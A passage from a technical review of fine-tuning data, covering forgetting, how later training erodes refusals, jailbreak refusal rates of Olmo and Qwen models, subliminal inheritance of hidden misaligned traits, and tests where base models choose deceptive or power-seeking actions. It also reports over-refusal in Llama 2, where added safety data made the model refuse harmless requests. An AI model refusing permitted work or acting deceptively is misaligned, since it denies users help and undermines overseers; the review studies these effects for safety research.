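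Sheikh then trained each adapter for one more epoch on everyday instructions. The version with repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two stayed within a point of their earlier scores. The third version had just as few problems as the one with repeated solutions, so the damage came from repeating the same text. Merging the first adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss at this stage. The effect recurred in other runs, but its size varied almost fivefold in a harsher test, so the 9.4-point drop isn't a reliable estimate for other models.

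This is a good reason to generate several responses per prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, even if repeating one response several times would give the same score at first. It is unclear whether new solutions would also teach a model to finish as quickly as repeated ones, because Sheikh started with a model that could already solve nearly all the problems.

### Coverage and depth

Counting examples treats a near-duplicate the same as an example of a new task. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes two other measures: coverage, the range of tasks in a dataset, and information depth, how much a model can learn from each example.

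To measure coverage, they use software that places examples with similar meanings close together on a two-dimensional map. They divide the map into a grid of 500 by 500 squares and count the occupied ones. For the depth of example $j$, they use

$$\text{depth}_j = \frac{L_{\text{base}}(j) - L_{\text{SFT}}(j)}{T_j} \times k_j$$

where $L_{\text{base}}(j)$ is a base model's total loss on the response and $L_{\text{SFT}}(j)$ is the loss after fine-tuning on a separate sample of the data. $T_j$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $k_j$ is the number of skills or areas of knowledge it requires, according to an automatic labelling system. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a 200-token response from 300 to 200, and the response requires three skills. Its depth is then $100/200 \times 3 = 1.5$. Creative writing tends to have higher raw values than maths, so Wu and colleagues rank each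 example only against others in the same region of the map.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each of 36 datasets, which they designed to differ in coverage and depth. Together, these two measures explained more than 70% of the variation in loss on unseen examples. The number of examples couldn't explain any of that variation, because every dataset had 20,000. Coverage and depth might explain less of the variation among ordinary datasets, which also differ in other ways, such as the accuracy of their responses.

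They also used the measures to choose data, dividing the map into regions and taking the deepest example from each. The table shows a Qwen maths model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark after training on a random or a selected subset of about 650,000 maths examples.

| Examples used | Random (%) | Selected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 56.4 | 62.2 |
| 50,000 | 59.1 | 63.6 |
| 100,000 | 58.6 | 64.9 |

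With randomly chosen examples, accuracy stopped improving after 50,000, and 20,000 selected examples beat 100,000 random ones. The comparison controlled for the number of examples but not the number of tokens, and the pool mixed short solutions with long reasoning traces, so the selected examples may simply have been longer. In a separate test with general instructions, models trained on the full pool of 2 million examples sometimes did worse on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, than models trained on a subset.

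Coverage would also explain why new prompts seemed to help AceReason-Nemotron more than extra responses. A new problem can add something the data doesn't yet cover, whereas another response to an old problem will usually be similar to the existing examples.

### When SFT damages existing knowledge

More supervised fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling what it learned in pretraining. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted factual questions about places into categories by how often the model could already complete the fact correctly. They fine-tuned Llama models on one category at a time and tested them on other questions. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

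| How often the model already knew the training facts | 240 examples (%) | 1,920 examples (%) | 1,920 examples, largest changes undone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| In 25–50% of attempts | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| In more than 75% of attempts | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

Ye and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 1,920 examples can leave a model up to 14% worse than fine-tuning on 240. That figure compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it reflects differences in both the amount of data and its content. In their table, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered accuracy by about 10 points for unknown facts and half a point for partly known facts, and raised it slightly for well-known facts. The damage therefore came mainly from training on many facts that the model didn't know.

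Training on facts the model didn't know also lowered its accuracy on facts it had known well. On test questions that the original model could answer reliably, accuracy was 83.5% after training on 1,920 unknown facts and 93.2% after training on well-known ones.

However, SFT had apparently made much of this knowledge harder to retrieve without erasing it. For the last column of the table, Ye and colleagues reset the 20% of parameters that had changed most during SFT to their pretrained values. This undid more than 90% of the total change and recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the unknown facts.

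These models trained for one epoch on short answers about a single subject, so a broad mix of chat data might do less harm. But other experiments point to similar side effects. When Zhang and colleagues updated every parameter, more translation data often made their models worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Kopiczko and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and found some loss after every SFT run. Repeating 200 examples caused less loss than training on new ones for the same number of updates, which suggests that the amount of new material matters as well as the amount of training.

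### How much data for which goal?

For tone and format, a developer should start with a small, varied set of examples, since LIMA needed only 1,000. If the resulting model has the right style but often fails to finish its answers, the GPQA results suggest making more passes over the same examples before collecting new ones. For ordinary tasks with short outputs, experiments by O'Neill and colleagues suggest stopping after about two passes.

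Reasoning benefits from much larger fine-tuning sets. The results from Liu and colleagues support adding new problems first, then new responses, and training for around five epochs. Using different responses in each epoch should also make the model less fragile if another stage follows on the same adapter. A developer who plans a long RL stage can use a smaller set, because RL closed most of the gap between the AceReason-Nemotron models.

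For agent work, SWE-Master supports putting effort into selecting transcripts of successful attempts at tasks that the teacher model sometimes failed. Testing the model after each epoch is useful because the gains may level off by the fourth. RL can then improve the model further, as it did for SWE-Master, whose solve rate rose from 57.8% to 61.4%.

SFT is a risky way to add new facts, because in experiments by Ye and colleagues, training on unknown facts did the most damage to the model's knowledge of old ones. Putting the facts in the prompt is safer and can work better, as it did in a news-event test by Raghavendra and colleagues for the model already trained on question answering. If the facts must be in the weights, the developer should test the model on unrelated facts before and after training.

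## Does the imbalance make trained-in behaviour easy to lose?

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless. One proposed cause is the imbalance between pretraining and SFT data. On this view, a model keeps the tendencies it learned from trillions of tokens of general text, and almost any further training lets them return. The SFT share would then be a rough measure of how durable a model's assistant behaviour is.

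### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. Like Vergara-Browne and colleagues, they treat a language model as compression software. Training on several datasets then means finding one code that compresses all of them. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the code that saves the most space overall favours the largest dataset.

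Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of later data. For each of the first two, $\gamma$ measures how well the model compresses that dataset. Their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As later data is added, compression of the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

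For Llama 2, $k$ is about 9,000 or more, while for the largest K2-Horizon model it is about 46. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the thousandfold growth in SFT data since 2023 has made alignment much less lopsided, though Ji and colleagues didn't test models that differ in this way.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent of one another and that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the second assumption the main weakness of their theory.

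A bigger problem is that the theorem treats all three datasets as one mixture and ignores their order. If training worked like that, Llama 2's SFT set would hardly have affected the model, because it made up about 0.01% of the mixture. In practice, the data a model sees last has an influence far out of proportion to its volume.

The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher $\gamma$ should mean better compression, yet they interpret a rise in $\gamma$ as a loss. The theorem is therefore better support for a claim about the relative size of the two changes than for a claim that alignment gets worse.

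### What the elasticity experiments found

In one of their two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during SFT and collected responses from each. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and vice versa. Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three base models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca data, the loss was 0.159 going from the second version back to the first and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

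They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the two directions use different target texts, and an earlier version's responses may be easier to predict. The later version also passed through the earlier one's state during training, so returning to it may be easy for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

The other experiment is closer to the practical worry that trained-in behaviour is easy to lose. Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started out more positive, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. The pattern was the same when safe and unsafe conversations replaced the reviews.

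This fits the idea of a model springing back, but fits the dataset-size explanation less well. In the spring analogy, a larger alignment set is a stiffer spring, so models trained on more alignment data should lose less of that training. Here they lost more. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had moved further from their pretrained state, which makes distance the cause rather than the amount of data.

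One experiment varied the amount of pretraining by using snapshots of TinyLlama, a small model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Later snapshots reverted to their earlier behaviour faster. This is the most direct evidence that the amount of pretraining matters, although successive snapshots of one training run can differ in more than the number of tokens.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

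Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a different drawback of long pretraining. They fine-tuned pretraining snapshots of OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each snapshot. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC, a test of school science questions, than the 2.3-trillion-token model. Overall, it performed about as well as the fine-tuned snapshot from 1.5 trillion tokens.

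Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion. Nobody has established that the threshold depends on tokens per parameter. If it does, SmolLM3 and the smaller K2-Horizon model are past it, at more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

In overtraining, fine-tuning damages what the model learned in pretraining. This result is therefore not more evidence of elasticity, in which a model loses what it learned in fine-tuning and returns to its pretrained state.

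The proposed mechanism is that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Eventually, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

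They also derived the effect for a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$th pattern, $d$ the number of dimensions and $s$ the size of the noise, then learning that pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

$$(2ds^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

For a strong pattern this is negative, so the loss can fall. Once the patterns are weaker than $2ds^2$, learning another one always makes the noisy model worse, because the noise can disrupt that pattern too.

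Random noise contains no data, so it can't pull a model towards any particular dataset. But a model that responds more strongly to any change to its weights would also respond more strongly to training on a few negative film reviews. This sensitivity could explain the TinyLlama result without any pull back towards the pretraining data.

### Is the learning rate responsible?

Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss of the base model. Several groups now suspect that this step makes the model fragile. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$, the resulting increase in the pretraining loss is approximately

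$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Researchers call a model with high curvature sharp. If the curvature doubles, the same update does twice as much damage. Theory suggests that training holds the greatest curvature to around $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth would allow curvature to rise tenfold.

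Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined public snapshots of existing models. SmolLM3 is useful here because Hugging Face held its learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. The model's sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but they describe the link between decay and sharpness as correlational.

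The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters to the same SFT loss and found that higher learning rates led to more forgetting. They recommend the lowest rate that still gives good results on the fine-tuning task.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) make a controlled comparison that isn't possible with public snapshots. They pretrained models on the same data with and without learning rate decay, then fine-tuned each one on the Tülu 3 SFT data. The table shows the difference in average benchmark score, in points, between the models without decay and the best model with decay.

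| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Same, plus 500 billion tokens of midtraining | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Before SFT, every model without decay was weaker than its counterpart with decay, but after SFT it was stronger. The models with decay were also two to three times as sharp. The gains after SFT are small, and the smallest could be noise, but their direction is consistent.

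Changing the training algorithm can also reduce sharpness. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues, including Springer (2026), used a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. On a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with the standard algorithm and 0.1 with the new one. They also tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, using the method only for 50 billion tokens of midtraining. After maths fine-tuning, this model had forgotten 31% less than one with ordinary midtraining.

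Watts and colleagues also confirmed the original finding. With the standard algorithm, small models became more sensitive as they trained on more tokens. But a change in method late in training removed a good part of the damage, so the amount of pretraining evidently doesn't by itself determine how much a model will forget.

All of this work on learning rates measures general ability or pretraining loss after fine-tuning, not whether a model keeps a habit it learned from SFT, such as declining a request.

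### Narrow fine-tuning data

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards one behaviour, then towards its opposite, with 8,192 examples at each stage. The models quickly returned to where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. This partly conflicts with the finding by Ji and colleagues that models lose the trained behaviour faster after more alignment training.

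The return happened in both directions. A model trained on bad advice lost most of its misaligned behaviour after a few steps of training on good advice. This doesn't rule out elasticity, because in each case the model moved back towards its earlier state.

Huang and colleagues explain the return by how narrow the learned behaviour is. In the simplest version of their theory, the force that undoes alignment is

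$$F = -\pi_+ \sum_i p_i^2 + \pi_- \sum_j q_j^2$$

Here $\pi_+$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned response, and $\pi_-$ is the probability that it doesn't. The $p_i$ are the shares of the different responses among the aligned ones, and the $q_j$ are the shares among the rest. Suppose a model declines 90% of a set of harmful requests. If it always uses the same sentence, the first term is −0.9. If it chooses equally among ten sentences, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the term is −0.09. The formula has no term for the size of the pretraining set, although pretraining influences the probabilities.

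In one experiment, researchers trained models on four sets of safe responses to the same prompts. The first set repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten refusal sentences, the third had full responses from another model, and the fourth had those responses rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, including when the later training data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. However, the full responses are much longer than a one-line refusal, so those sets also contained far more text to learn from. Comparing one sentence with ten isolates the effect of variety better, because length stays about the same.

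Some effects of the earlier training also remained after the behaviour was lost. Huang and colleagues picked out models whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level and measured how well these models predicted the safe responses from the first stage. In one run, a model with 1,024 steps of earlier safety training still gave each token of those responses about 40% more probability than the original model did. Models with more earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster. A simple return to the pretrained state can't explain these results. A model can therefore appear to have lost a behaviour, good or bad, that a little training would bring back.

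### Putting alignment into pretraining

If models tend to return to their pretrained state, developers could try to make that state safer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored 600 billion tokens of web text for safety and had a language model rewrite risky passages, adding context, which produced more than 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They also turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which one speaker politely declines a request, and inserted a warning tag into risky passages.

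The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, but refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. The rewritten text alone was about twice the size of K2-V2's whole SFT run, so the method used much more safety data than a developer would normally use in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues also report that warning tags taught only during fine-tuning stopped working after further training on harmless data.

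*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters material out of the pretraining data of open-weight models to make their safeguards resistant to tampering. A model can't revert to knowledge it never had, so anyone who wanted it to have that knowledge would need to teach it from scratch.

The baseline in *Alignment Pretraining* was an unfiltered model from that project with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Other models of the same size were trained on different amounts of text about AI. For two of them, synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems made up about 1% of the training data. In the test, each base model was given a scenario and chose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

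| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions (%) | Questions on topics without synthetic text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

All the models then went through the same SFT, about 4 billion tokens including 150,000 safety examples, followed by preference tuning. The model with extra text about well-behaved AI was still 25 points below the ordinary one on the main questions when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The result on topics without synthetic text makes simple memorization unlikely. But choosing between two written options is an easier test than behaving well over a long task. The safety examples in the SFT data also mostly covered misuse such as toxic content, while the test was about deception and seeking power.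 SFT aimed at those subjects might have closed more of the gap.

About 5.5 billion tokens of text on well-behaved AI had this effect within a corpus a hundred times larger. Adding the text only during midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit. So a small amount of relevant data can outweigh a large amount of ordinary text, even when it isn't included from the start.

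### Telling the explanations apart

The effect of pretraining size is hard to isolate, because a longer run usually has a different learning-rate schedule too. The results for SmolLM3 suggest that more tokens do little harm while the learning rate is constant. But in the small models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, sensitivity rose with the number of tokens even though the learning rate always ended at zero. These results are compatible if longer pretraining does harm mainly while the learning rate is decaying, perhaps because a longer schedule spends more steps at low rates.

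*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing general text into fine-tuning made the new task easier to learn. With the total number of training steps held constant, it made the Flan instructions 1.87 times as data-efficient and maths data 1.49 times. The benefit for code was small, at 1.09 times. These results also count against the idea that the two kinds of data simply compete for influence by volume, because adding general text should then make the new task harder to learn.

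The most relevant evidence on the order of training comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which used the same data sources but introduced safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, and the advantage was clearest after later fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting from the beginning worked better when the software also steered the model towards safe responses as it generated text. A later start presumably means less safety text, so the amount of text alone is again a poor guide to whether trained-in behaviour lasts.

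The strongest evidence that narrow fine-tuning data makes trained-in behaviour easier to lose comes from Sheikh's maths experiment. A model trained on repeated solutions lost far more accuracy in the next stage than one trained on varied solutions. Both had the same amount of pretraining and nearly the same amount of fine-tuning, so the variety of the text is the likely cause. However, that experiment measured maths, and Huang and colleagues' safety sets differed in length as well as variety.

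On this evidence, the imbalance is probably not the main reason that fine-tuned behaviour is easy to lose. A proper test would take base models trained on different numbers of tokens at the same constant learning rate, give each the same SFT data and then the same unrelated training, and measure how much of the SFT behaviour was left. None of these experiments does that. Until one does, a low SFT share is weak evidence that a model's alignment is fragile, and a safety set made up largely of one stock refusal is a better reason for concern.

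## How much fine-tuning data concerns safety, and who wrote it?

About 4% of the SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model (89,642 of 2,268,468) come from collections of safety prompts, based on the size Ai2 published for each source. The table shows the corresponding counts for the Instruct model and for the preference tuning of both models.

| Collection | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Think preference tuning | Instruct preference tuning |
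|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,227 | 10,957 | 927 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 38,315 | 49,373 | 5,338 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 49,965 | 5,616 | 12,431 |
| Total | 89,642 | 110,295 | 11,881 | 26,671 |
| Share of all prompts | 4.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 10.3% |

CoCoNot is largely about requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, even when they are harmless. The user may have assumed something false, left out information the model needs, or asked for something it can't do. WildGuardMix is training data for WildGuard, a classifier that labels prompts and responses as harmful or not. It contains harmful and harmless prompts, some of them disguised. WildJailbreak focuses on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It also includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so part of the safety data teaches the model to answer rather than refuse.

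These are shares of examples. The safety share of tokens is probably smaller, because the maths traces are so long. The shares also exclude safety work that removes data. For instance, Ettinger and colleagues removed conversations tagged as unsafe from WildChat, a collection of real user chats.

The share also depends on how much other data is in the mix, so a falling share doesn't mean that a developer put less work into safety. Ai2 reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 in Olmo 3 Instruct. If Tülu 3 had at least as many of them as Olmo 3 Instruct, they made up about 12% of its 939,000 prompts, and the share fell by more than half in Olmo 3 Instruct because Ai2 added other material, such as reasoning puzzles and tool use, while the safety set stayed roughly the same size.

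Adding safety examples can also lower a model's scores on benchmarks that don't measure safety. When Ai2 added them to a small instruction mix for an earlier model, the average score on eight general benchmarks of this kind fell from 29.0 to 27.0, the lowest result for any of the eight additions it tried. Most of the drop was in coding. In a similar test with reasoning data, also on benchmarks that didn't measure safety, adding safety examples raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9.

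### Human-written safety data for Llama 2

In 2023, people still wrote most of the safety data. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might draw an unsafe response, then wrote the response the model should give. Their instructions covered topics such as crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and tactics such as role play, false premises and misspelling. A good response dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and added more information where possible.

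Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations for Llama 2 after "only a few thousand". The model had quickly learned to write safe responses, often more detailed than the average annotator's. If the number was 3,000, safety made up about 11% of the model's 27,540 SFT examples.

Most of the later safety work used preferences. Annotators wrote a risky prompt, compared several responses from the model and picked the safest. Meta trained a separate reward model on these choices and used it in RL. It also had Llama 2 write some of its own safety data. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt and kept the response only if the safety reward model scored it above the one Llama 2 gave without the instruction. It then trained the model to give the kept response without the instruction.

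Meta left toxic text in the pretraining data. In a sample of the English documents, a classifier rated about 0.2% as more likely than not to be toxic. Touvron and colleagues wanted the base model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and worried that heavy filtering could accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They say that models pretrained on less filtered data needed fewer examples for safety tuning, but give no figures. On ToxiGen, a test that prompts models to write hateful text about minorities, the share of toxic output from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after all the fine-tuning stages.

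### What more safety data did to Llama 2

Meta also tested how much safety data the model needed. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on each mix for two epochs, then scored the six resulting models with its safety and helpfulness reward models.

The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same. The scores run from 0 to 1. One prompt, which asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, shows the change in more detail.

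| Safety pool used | Approximate share of the mix | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.38 |

With 10% of the pool, the model made a rude joke about wrinkles and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it began with a refusal but then offered milder jokes. With 50% or more, it gave no jokes. For this prompt, nearly all the gain in safety came before safety data reached 3% of the mix, and adding more mainly made the response less useful. But Meta chose the prompt as an illustration, so the behaviour may change at different levels for other requests.

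Average helpfulness stayed stable, but false refusals increased, meaning the model declined more legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. The rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that Meta wrote to look dangerous. In one of these, the user asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model warned about cocaine. Another user asked for a "bomb drink" for a party and got a lecture about serving alcohol to minors.

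Both reward models were trained on data from Meta's annotators, so the experiment measures agreement with Meta's guidelines as much as safety in general. It is still useful because it varied the amount of safety data while holding the helpfulness data fixed. The results suggest that a small share of safety data can have a large effect, and that the benefit of adding more depends on how one counts false refusals.

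### The models that wrote Olmo 3's responses

By the time of Olmo 3, other models were writing nearly all the responses, but people, including chatbot users, still wrote some of the prompts. The table divides the 7-billion-parameter Think model's SFT data by the author of the responses.

| Author | Main subjects | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | Maths, science, code, precise instructions | 1,766,758 | 78% |
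| DeepSeek R1 | Chat, safety, other languages, tables | 283,074 | 12% |
| Not named | Maths and code from two existing datasets, Olmo's identity | 218,636 | 10% |

DeepSeek R1 therefore wrote all the responses to the safety prompts, and these make up almost a third of its examples. To keep unwanted traits of the teacher models out of the data, Ai2 removed reasoning traces that contained a lot of Chinese text or reflected Chinese political values, and responses that mentioned other developers or a model's cutoff date. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, it also removed responses in which a model identified itself as something other than Olmo, along with some irrelevant prompts. This reduced the total by only 0.6% but the safety collections by 3.8%, perhaps because a model is more likely to describe itself when declining a request than when solving a math problem.

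Another 290 examples teach the model that it is Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues say keeping a model's identity intact takes "a meaningful amount of data work" when so much of its training text comes from other models.

The filters checked whether maths answers were right, whether code passed its tests and whether responses followed precise instructions. The published filtering figures show no similar removals from the three safety collections, so if DeepSeek R1 complied with a harmful request, its response could have stayed in the data as an example to imitate.

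### What a student learns from its teacher's responses

The safety results suggest that the choice of teacher mattered. The next table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, some harmful and the rest harmless but written in the same style. All the models have about 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think after SFT | 17.6 | 99.2 |
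| Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses | 13.7 | 99.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct after SFT | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct after preference tuning | 51.5 | 99.6 |
| Qwen 3 without reasoning | 25.7 | 99.3 |

Olmo 3 Think and the Qwen model in the second row started from different base models, but both were trained on R1's outputs, and they behave almost identically on this test. On another set of jailbreaks, their refusal rates are 16.7% and 46.0%, so the shared teacher doesn't fully explain how they respond to jailbreaks.

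Think and Instruct share most of their safety prompts, which make up 4% of one model's mix and 5% of the other's, but Instruct refused nearly five times as many harmful prompts as Think after SFT. Ai2 doesn't say who or what wrote Instruct's safety responses, but it replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses throughout Instruct's mix with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A different teacher model is therefore a plausible cause of the gap.

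Other differences could have contributed. Instruct started from the Think SFT model, so it trained on similar safety prompts twice. It also answers without a reasoning trace, which may make refusal more likely. Qwen 3 refused 25.7% of the harmful prompts without reasoning and 12.6% with it. That gap is much smaller than the 66 points between Instruct and Think, but the effect could be larger in Olmo than in Qwen.

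During preference tuning, the share of harmful prompts that Instruct refused fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, and it came to answer almost all the harmless ones. Both changes made it behave more like Qwen 3, which wrote the preferred response in many of the pairs. Ai2 had chosen the preferred responses by model size, without judging which response in a pair was safer. The model became easier to jailbreak even though safety prompts made up 10% of the preference data, twice their share of the SFT data.

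### Traits that don't appear in the text

A student model may also pick up traits that nobody could find by reading its training data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher model told to be obsessed with cats writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers may name cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

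*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in seven new tasks and warns that a student could inherit misalignment in this way even after a developer has filtered the data. Reading or filtering the responses would then not protect against a harmful trait the developer didn't know to look for.

The danger is probably much smaller when the teacher and student have different origins. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that researchers don't observe the effect in that case, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* says only that it is most consistent when both come from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activations, and training on the teacher's output teaches the student a similar direction.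 Researchers still don't know why the two have to be the same model.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists demonstrations in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in small Qwen and Gemma models, but its title attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, developers who update every parameter instead of training an adapter have less to worry about.

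Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 from scratch, so the model shares no starting weights with its teachers, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. On this evidence, Olmo 3 is unlikely to have inherited traits that don't show in the text those teachers wrote, and the visible content of that text matters more. The risk of hidden inheritance is higher when a developer trains a model on the output of its own related models. DeepSeek-V4, which learned from several expert models, would be an example if the experts and the final model all started from the same base model.

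### Safety scores by training stage

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model made its largest recorded safety gain during RL, whose data had no safety category. Ai2 released a first version after 750 steps of RL, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Test | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL | After extended RL |
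|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks refused (%) | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| Safe responses on HarmBench (%) | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused (%) | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered (%) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

The base model has no score on this scale, so the table can't show how much SFT contributed. The score rose by half a point with preference tuning, which included 11,881 safety prompts, and by 14.8 points with the extra RL.

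The average covers six tests, and most of them reward refusal. Four use prompts meant to produce harmful output and give credit for a refusal or a safe response. Only WildJailbreak and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, also give credit for answering harmless questions. A model that refused everything would score 100 on the first four, 50 on WildJailbreak and about 44 on XSTest:

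$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 50 + 44}{6} \approx 82$$

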